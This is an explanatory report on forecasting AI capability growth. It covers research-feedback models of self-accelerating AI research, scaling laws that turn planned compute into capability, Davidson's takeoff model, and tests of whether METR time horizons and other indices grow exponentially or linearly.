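Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β for AI from the formula for a growing research effort. Since g settles at λn/β, the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of about 1, three times Bloom's figure for the American economy. If research input rose in proportion to efficiency, a ratio of 1 would make growth exponential, while a slightly higher ratio would make it speed up and a slightly lower one would make it slow down.

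Today's AI does only part of the research, so they measure how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three links and asks whether the result exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is about 1, so when efficiency doubles, research effort must also double to keep the growth rate from falling. The last link is estimated using the ECI, on which doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must therefore be enough to double research effort, which requires each point to increase it by about 15%.

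The middle link is the least certain, and any estimate of it is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. To meet the 15% condition, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

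Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from engineers' own reports. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, equivalent to 2–4% per point. AI also raises engineers' total research output by less than it speeds up their tasks, since research needs other inputs.

However, the 15% condition depends heavily on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The table varies only that estimate, using the range that Cunningham and colleagues collect.

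| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | λ/β | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Basic training, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Basic training, leading models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Basic training, general estimate | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

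The highest estimate, a tenfold yearly gain, gives a threshold of 9% per point, and the other estimates all give higher thresholds. But a tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. Training compute has also been growing four- to fivefold a year, and together the two would have raised the ECI by about 24 points a year, far more than it has risen.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The latest points on the index may be worth much more than the earlier ones. Two of the people who wrote the paper call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

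Forethought, a research organisation, is more optimistic about the strength of the feedback. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' result, because the paper considers full automation, while the 9% describes people working with AI assistants.

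### What could weaken the loop

A ratio of 1 produces exponential growth under full automation only if all research inputs rise together. AI can supply labour, but experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If firms spend efficiently, an input's share of the cost shows how much a small increase in it adds to research effort. If labour's share stayed at a third, doubling the labour with the same chips would raise effort by about 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. With λ and β both at 1, fully automated research would then produce growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

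Whether the share would stay constant depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with more thought, and attempts to measure this have been inconclusive. Labour might replace some chips if better ideas make each experiment more informative. If labour can't replace chips, progress will slow further as labour becomes abundant and chips remain scarce.

New algorithms may also need larger training runs before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect unless T also increases.

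Capability growth could also speed up only temporarily. Suppose that training consists of two processes, each of which uses half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process ten times more efficient, training needs 55% as much compute as before. Even if that process needed no compute, training would still need 50%, so AI can at most double total efficiency.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers say that agents find only the easy improvements. One example is the public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, which METR used for its expenditure horizon. According to The Decoder, the contest's 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain. If the hours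 per gain stayed constant, a fixed team would make exponential progress (β = 0). But AI agents that started from one of the latest records made only small contributions.

Data could also limit capability growth, since teaching AI a job may require millions of recorded examples of people doing it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)* (2026) concludes that such limits would delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

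Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives more weight to friction. It predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. For an explosion, AI would have to keep improving itself, with each model bringing a larger gain than the last and no efficiency lost along the way. Like Chollet's claim, the prediction of more linear progress is hard to test without a unit of capability, though progress on the ECI already looks nearly linear.

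Even a real acceleration might be narrow. AI could become much better at tasks that computers can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as quickly at the messier work that most of the economy depends on. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover methods that help with everything else.

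### A worked case: eighteen months to superhuman research

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a version of the research equation to study how long rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows according to:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

K is the leading developer's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it used to make AI more capable, set at one half. The exponent ε plays the same role as λ. It is set at 1/2, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. The function φ(F) represents AI's help with research, which makes each unit of research effort ten times as productive at the end as at the start.

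Gan chooses the remaining constant so that the whole journey takes 18 months. By the end, the growth in compute makes research 2.8 times as fast and AI's help makes it 10 times as fast, so capability rises 28 times as fast as at the beginning. Solving the equation gives the time for each quarter of the index:

| Part of the index | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 11.0 months |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4.1 months |
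| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.9 months |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.0 month |

The first half of the 18-month journey takes about 15 months and the second about three. Growing compute and growing help from AI both contribute to this speed-up. If only compute grew and the journey still took 18 months, the halfway point would come after 11.2 months. If only AI's help grew, it would come after 13.7 months.

If we define A = 10^F, so that A runs from 1 to 10, the formula becomes the research equation with β = −1, and A grows hyperbolically. A would become infinite shortly after month 19 if the formula continued past F = 1, but Gan's index stops there. A reaches the middle of its range in month 17, two months later than F does.

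Gan assumes the tenfold gain and takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so none of this is evidence that AI will accelerate. He calls the numbers illustrative. The group's published forecasts for this stretch have median times of 9 to 18 months, but the slowest tenth of outcomes take at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast. Gan also tests a 36-month version. With the same assumptions about compute and research, it reaches the halfway point at about month 32, so the second half still takes only around four months.

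The equation also shows why a pause would become harder to maintain. If developers stop capability research but keep installing chips, F stays constant while K continues to double, so anyone who secretly resumes can advance faster than before. In Gan's example, a country six months behind the frozen leader would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, but less than six months if it broke it after two years of compliance.

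## How do scaling laws turn planned compute into a capability forecast?

Companies commit money to computing power (compute) well before the models that will use it exist, so a forecaster can work forwards from planned spending. Money buys compute, more compute lowers a model's error, lower error raises its test scores, and at some level of ability AI can take over a given share of human work. The evidence is good for the early steps and poor for the last one.

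### From spending to compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) puts GPT-2 at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, so each successive model used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Training compute has recently grown by an estimated four to five times a year.

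Compute grows because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) describes an earlier projection in which FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 1.32-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, spending must then grow 3.8-fold a year. At that pace, a developer who spends $1 billion on a training run this year would need to spend about $300 billion, or 1% of American GDP, on one in a little over four years.

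### From compute to error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25%, and a loss of 3 corresponds to 5%.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as compute, training data or the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) increases. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and training data. Their results suggest using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so doubling both takes about four times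 the compute.

With the budget well divided, the scaling law is:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss, and α determines how fast it falls as compute grows.

Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05 for compute, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes 8.6 years.

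The millionfold figure depends on whether the fit includes a floor. Kaplan's formula has none (E = 0), so all of the error counts as reducible. Suppose instead that a millionfold increase in compute cuts the loss from 6 to 3, as in Kaplan's chart, but that the floor is 2. The reducible error then falls from 4 to 1, which makes α about 0.1, and halving that error takes only a thousandfold increase in compute, or 4.3 years. The total loss flattens as it nears a floor, even if the reducible part keeps falling at the same rate, which could also explain why Hoffmann's curve bends on a logarithmic chart. In its essay, Forethought instead interprets the bend as even worse scaling than Kaplan's.

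More broadly, Ord objects that needing so much more input for each gain is what one expects from brute force. He thinks better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result without changing how steeply that requirement rises as results improve. But halving the loss is not a natural unit of progress, because a fall from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability the model gives to the right token twentyfold. The scaling law predicts the loss well but does not measure the value of a lower loss.

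### Why the same compute gives a straight line and an exponential

Suppose compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor G each year, so that C = C₀ · Gᵗ after t years. If a score S rises with the logarithm of compute, then:

S = a + b · ln C = (a + b · ln C₀) + (b · ln G) · t

The score gains b · ln G every year, which is linear growth. If some other measure M rises as a power of compute, then:

M = m · Cᵖ = (m · C₀ᵖ) · (Gᵖ)ᵗ

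M grows exponentially, by a factor of Gᵖ each year. The reducible error is multiplied by G⁻ᵅ each year, so if α is 0.05 and compute grows fivefold a year, the error shrinks by 7.7% a year.

Both shapes appear in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted two formulas to data on real models:

capability = 0.168 × ln C + b

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

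Capability is the score on an early version of the ECI, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and b is algorithm quality. Substituting the first formula into the second makes the time horizon proportional to C^0.62. If compute grows fivefold a year and the algorithms stay the same, each year capability rises by 0.27 points and the time horizon grows by a factor of 2.7.

By these formulas, a developer needs about three times the training compute to double the horizon. Whether the extra compute pays for itself depends on how much a longer horizon is worth. If an AI's value equals the wages of the person it replaces, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, so value grows more slowly than compute.

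OpenAI has published charts that imply a much better return, with its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. If compute caused the revenue, revenue would rise in proportion to compute, an exponent of 1. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord finds it implausible that anything as messy as revenue would follow such a neat rule. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, and the matching growth rates alone can't establish which causes which.

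### How much do better algorithms add?

Forecasters multiply training compute by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute. If developers use five times as much compute and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

Ho and colleagues estimate the algorithmic gain in two steps. They first look at families of models that Meta trained with the same methods at different sizes. Models within a family differ in capability only because of compute, including the data and parameters that scale with it, so each family shows how much capability rises with compute. This slope, k, is 0.168. They then subtract the effect of compute from the progress of the leading models over time and attribute the remainder, 0.297 points a year, to algorithms. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

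That estimate is very sensitive to the slope:

| Model family used | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

If k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so more of the observed progress is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but have no strong reason to drop it, so their overall range is 1 to 50 times. When they track the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest capability, the central estimate rises to ninefold.

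The method also assumes that a new algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. If some algorithms are useful only in larger runs, algorithmic progress would slow when compute growth slowed.

Ord uses an older Epoch AI estimate in which algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows fourfold, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. With Ho's central estimate for algorithmic progress and fivefold growth in compute, effective compute would grow thirtyfold a year.

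### From error to particular abilities

The loss averages a model's errors over a vast amount of text, but an employer wants to know whether the model can do a particular job. Loss and job performance can improve at very different rates. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. If its reliability on each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Someone who counts only completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

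Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly "emergent". Some attribute the apparent jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, as in this example, while others think performance really does jump once the loss falls below a threshold. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also lists tasks on which larger models do worse, and tasks on which performance falls and then recovers as models grow.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend.

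Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. Forecasters often predict the loss from compute and then the test score from the loss, which lets the errors of both steps build up. The team, at Apple, predicted the score directly:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing. The formula gives an S-shaped curve when compute is on a logarithmic axis. For example, if −ln Q halves with every tenfold increase in compute, a score of 5% rises to 22%, 47%, 69% and then 83% over four such increases. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so scores on a single test often look linear in log compute for a while.

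The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and used the smaller training runs to predict results for runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But when fitting the formula, the team left out runs that scored within five points of chance because their results were too noisy. The method can therefore forecast progress in a skill that has begun to appear, but not when a new skill will emerge.

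Converting compute into years shows how far ahead such forecasts reach. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes 14 months. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found forecasts of success rates on one benchmark useful when the smaller models they were based on had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, a gap that takes less than three years to close. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of coding problems from models with up to a thousand times less compute, though larger models did worse on some individual problems.

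These forecasts also work best when only scale changes. Research cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* found that loss and ability correspond closely if the training data stays the same, even when the model's design changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that models in general can have nearly identical losses but substantially different abilities. Developers also train models further after the main run, for instance to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can change test results a lot without changing the main run's compute.

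A laboratory planning a larger version of its current model can predict many of the new model's scores quite well. But a takeoff forecast has to cover a much larger increase in compute, several changes of method, and tasks that no current model can do.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Compute also improves recent models in two other ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. In inference scaling, the trained model writes more reasoning before it answers.

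Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares scaling up RL with scaling up inference, using OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a maths competition for strong high-school students, using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more compute.

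Ord then estimates how much more inference or RL compute would match the gain from one generation of GPT models, each of which used roughly 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Earlier studies suggest that the same gain needs about 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so he arrives at a millionfold increase in RL compute.

Scaling up RL has been cheap so far because it started from almost nothing. If a developer raises RL from 1% of the cost of pre-training to 10%, the total cost of training rises by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the company xAI suggested that RL for its Grok 4 model already cost as much as pre-training in July 2025. Ord calculates that increasing Grok 4's training compute a millionfold would require five new data centres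 for every chip xAI used and five years of the world's electricity.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000 figure, which comes from a few points on a company's charts. RL methods have probably improved since then. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, a better RL algorithm more than doubled the slope.

Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. If a new ability costs $50,000 per use at first and the price falls tenfold a year, it costs $500 two years later.

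Falling prices greatly affect how widely people use AI, but they are less help to a developer trying to reach a new capability level first, because that developer still pays the initial price. Because RL needs answers that a computer can check, Ord thinks recent benchmark gains overstate progress on work that nobody is testing.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly?

In the discussion thread, Ord says he expects appreciable slowing from 2027. He thinks the boost from adding chips, which has driven much of AI's progress since 2020, will become about half as important. Progress could slow even if the scaling laws hold perfectly, because the laws describe what developers would get from more compute, and developers may be unable to keep buying more. He also thinks high-quality text for pre-training is running out.

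The cost of training runs can't keep rising as a share of the economy forever, and at the pace calculated above it would reach 1% of American GDP in about four years. Training compute has also been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which can continue only if developers devote a larger share of those chips to each run.

If spending on training grew at the same 3% a year as the economy, and chips kept improving at 32% a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.36 a year. The table shows the results of Ho's two formulas at this growth rate, for a model that starts with a three-hour horizon. Algorithms add 0.297 points a year in every row.

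| Yearly growth in compute | Capability points gained a year | Yearly growth in horizon | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.57 | 8.1 times | 1,600 hours |
| 1.36 times | 0.35 | 3.6 times | 140 hours |
| None | 0.30 | 3.0 times | 80 hours |

Capability still grows linearly and the horizon exponentially in every row, but both grow more slowly in the lower rows. If compute growth slowed gradually from the first row's rate to the second's, capability would grow slower than linearly and the horizon slower than exponentially during the transition. The lower rows probably overestimate growth, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

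Ord allows that a new way of using compute may take over when the current ones reach their limits. Moore's law, the long rise in computer performance, may have consisted of many S-curves, each starting as the last one flattened. RL and inference scaling already took over from pre-training in this way. A forecaster who counts on this happening again is assuming a discovery that the scaling laws don't predict.

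### Davidson's model of takeoff

In his report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson continues to the final step of the forecast, automation. He asks how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to 100%.

He weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if using it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. About half of the world's $100 trillion GDP goes to labour, so AI that did 20% of the work would add roughly $10 trillion a year.

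In its simplest form, the model is one division:

years to cross the gap = log(gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The gap is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 100% of tasks, divided by the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess is 10,000. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, crossing the gap takes ln 10,000 / ln 15, or 3.4 years.

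| Gap | 2.3-fold growth a year | 15-fold | 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 10,000 times | 11 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 100 million times | 22 years | 6.8 years | 5.4 years |

The first growth column comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Bio Anchors* report, which Davidson built on. The rows cover the range of gaps that he says wouldn't surprise him.

He arrives at 10,000 by weighing very different kinds of evidence. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', which suggests a gap of only 10 to 100 if that difference is enough to go from 20% to 100%. Among humans, brain size correlates with IQ, and if AI followed the same relationship, 100 times more training compute would be worth about 110 IQ points.

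The gap appears larger between different kinds of task. AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, is about the same size as the language model GPT-1 but took 20,000 times more compute to train. If some jobs resemble playing *StarCraft II* and others resemble modeling language, AI will master them at very different times. Extrapolated benchmark results also suggest that the hardest tests require 10,000 to 100,000 times more compute than the easiest.

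Davidson's full model lets the growth rate change along the way. Investment rises once AI is plainly valuable, and AI takes over more and more of the research that improves chips and algorithms, following a version of the research equation. In his simulations, this automation makes the crossing about 2.5 times shorter. He gives the following probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Length of takeoff | Best guess | If AGI is much easier to train | Counting only AI research tasks |
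|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

His best guess assumes that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP. In the second column of probabilities, the assumption is 10³¹ FLOP, which leaves less room for a large gap between the compute needed to train AGI and the compute needed to train less capable AI. In the last column, the starting point is when AI can do 20% of AI research, which he expects before AI can do 20% of work in general.

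### Objections to the model

The size of the gap matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, but nobody can observe it. Davidson says the share of tasks AI could do is not straightforward to measure. In 2022, when the largest training run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, he thought AI would probably need more than 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute to do 20% of cognitive tasks. At twelvefold growth a year, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁸ within about three and a half years. A critic who thinks AI still falls well short of 20% could conclude that his starting point was too low, but the disagreement can't be settled without a measure of the share.

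The history of automation suggests that 20% may be a poor starting line. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the work that people did in 1700, most of it farming, without coming close to doing everything. AI could likewise do 20% of today's tasks by fairly simple means, decades before it could do the rest. Davidson accepts that this could make the gap very large. But he also argues that it could be small, because jobs consist of many connected tasks, and reorganising a business around an AI that can do only some of them takes years. AI might therefore become able to do most of a job before it is worth using for any of it.

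The model also omits the cost of data, which Davidson calls a significant limitation and which matters more if text is running out. He assumes that investment speeds up once firms see AI's potential, without modeling whether they could earn enough from it to justify ever larger training runs. These omissions could make the forecast takeoff too fast. However, he also gives about a 6% chance to a substantial jump in AI progress around the human level, which would make takeoff faster than the model's smooth curves imply.

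Even if the model correctly predicts when AI will gain new abilities, people may be slow to use them. Davidson expects AI to be able to do all cognitive tasks about three years after it can do 20% of them. But if developers can keep AI under control, Davidson expects its actual use to take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%.

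## Why is exponential growth thought more likely than linear growth, and do the data agree?

Forecasters have two main reasons to expect exponential progress in AI. Its inputs, such as compute and researchers, have grown exponentially, and many earlier technologies improved by a fairly steady percentage each year. But national productivity may have grown linearly, and the record of AI progress is so short that researchers still disagree about which curve fits it.

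### Precedents from other technologies

Moore's law originally described computer chips. In its general form, it holds that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law instead links cost to experience: cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In symbols, with c for cost, t for time and X for cumulative production:

Moore: c = c₀ · e^(−mt)

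Wright: c = c₁ · X^(−w)

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested such rules on the costs of 62 technologies. According to their summary, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's cost forecast was too low, the other's usually was too.

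Wright's law and Moore's law are equivalent if cumulative production, X, grows exponentially. Replacing X with X₀ · e^(gt) in Wright's formula gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. For example, if each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years. If a factory makes the same number of units each year, its cumulative production after the first year takes one more year to double, then two, then four, so each 20% cut takes twice as long as the last. The precedent for exponential progress therefore comes partly from industries whose production kept growing.

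In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) turned Moore's law into a forecast with error bars. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts further ahead are less certain. They tested the model on the past costs of 53 technologies, and it forecast them well. This history supports assuming that AI capability grows by a steady percentage, but it doesn't show what the percentage should be, because each technology's costs fell at a different rate.

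These studies also measured cost, whereas the argument about AI mostly concerns ability. People may be more likely to keep long cost records for technologies that succeeded.

### The case for linear growth

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) challenges the exponential view using total factor productivity (TFP), the output from given amounts of labour and capital. Philippon finds that TFP rises by a steady amount, so its percentage growth rate falls, whereas economists usually assume that this rate is steady.

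He used British data from 1600 to 1914 and American data from 1890 onwards. According to a summary by NYU Stern, his business school, American TFP has grown linearly for about 90 years, and the linear model beats the exponential one in every country with data. *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), by Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, again finds strong evidence for linear growth in American TFP, even when the statistical method starts by assuming that this is unlikely.

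Living standards can grow faster than linearly even when TFP grows linearly, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. In a standard growth model where a third of income goes to capital, output per worker is eventually proportional to TFP to the power 1.5. As TFP goes from 100 to 200 to 300, output per worker goes from 100 to 283 to 520. The gains get larger, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

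A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique of how Philippon compared the models. According to the critique, exponentials fit better over long periods in a fair comparison, and the linear model does well on recent data mostly because of its assumptions about random errors.

Philippon's long-run history is a series of straight lines, with the size of the yearly gain changing in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. A series of lines, each steeper than the last, can look exponential over a long period. Extending the latest line assumes that no further break will come, while extending the exponential assumes that breaks will keep coming. The same disagreement arises in the tests on AI.

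### METR's fits to the time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon and compared how well exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves fit it for 12 leading models released since 2019. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. They plot the linear and hyperbolic curves and call them poor fits, but don't give an R² for either.

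A straight line fits the data poorly. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in February 2019, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes in April 2025. A straight line between those points predicts a horizon of 73 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, while an exponential predicts 7 minutes. METR's original estimate was 5.4 minutes.

In the paper, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. The horizon at an 80% success rate is four to six times shorter than at 50%, but it doubles at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The trend looked similar on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

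The table shows that the doubling time is shorter for recent models. The estimates on the larger suite are from January 2026, when METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2019 | Larger | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
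| Since 2023 | Larger | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Larger | 89 days | 17 times |

(The 196 days on the original suite include models released after the paper. METR didn't retest the oldest models on the larger suite, so it reused their original estimates.)

If growth were purely exponential, the doubling time would be the same whatever the starting date. The shorter recent doubling times suggest that growth has sped up, though changing the tasks also shortened them. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January figures may no longer be exact.

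The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which must double 3.8 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would happen in April 2028 if the horizon doubles every 207 days, and in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. An error in the starting horizon matters less, because even if the true figure were only 6 hours, reaching a month would take just one more doubling.

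METR's latest additions can't settle which trend is right. On 8 May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Only 31 tasks in the January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The chart ends with Mythos, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026).

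Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, re-estimated the horizons without METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take humans. They instead fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty. Difficulty rose roughly in step with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks held back from the fitting.

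Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, because METR uses release dates only to plot its estimates, not to calculate them. They also estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, these estimates nearly matched the METR horizons on a logarithmic chart. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate on tasks longer than today's.

The evidence for exponential growth is weaker outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but time horizons differ greatly between areas and many of the data are less robust. The time a task takes humans also isn't always a good guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite work in which it predicted AI success poorly on video understanding and on a broad range of economically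 relevant tasks.

### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

A curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. A curve with more adjustable numbers can bend closer to every point, but it then fits the random errors too. The best safeguard is to test the curve on data that wasn't used to fit it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models only and used it to predict the later ones. They then added one more observation, refitted the curve and repeated. Their main score was the average error on models released in the following six months. They also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve scored best.

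The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Because Epoch AI took the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line in its analysis is an exponential in hours. The other curves change their meaning too:

| Curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon | What happens to the horizon in hours |
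|---|---|
| One straight line | It grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time |
| Two straight lines | It grows exponentially at two different rates |
| Quadratic | It grows faster than exponentially, with a shrinking doubling time |
| Exponential | Its percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described progress on each of the ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

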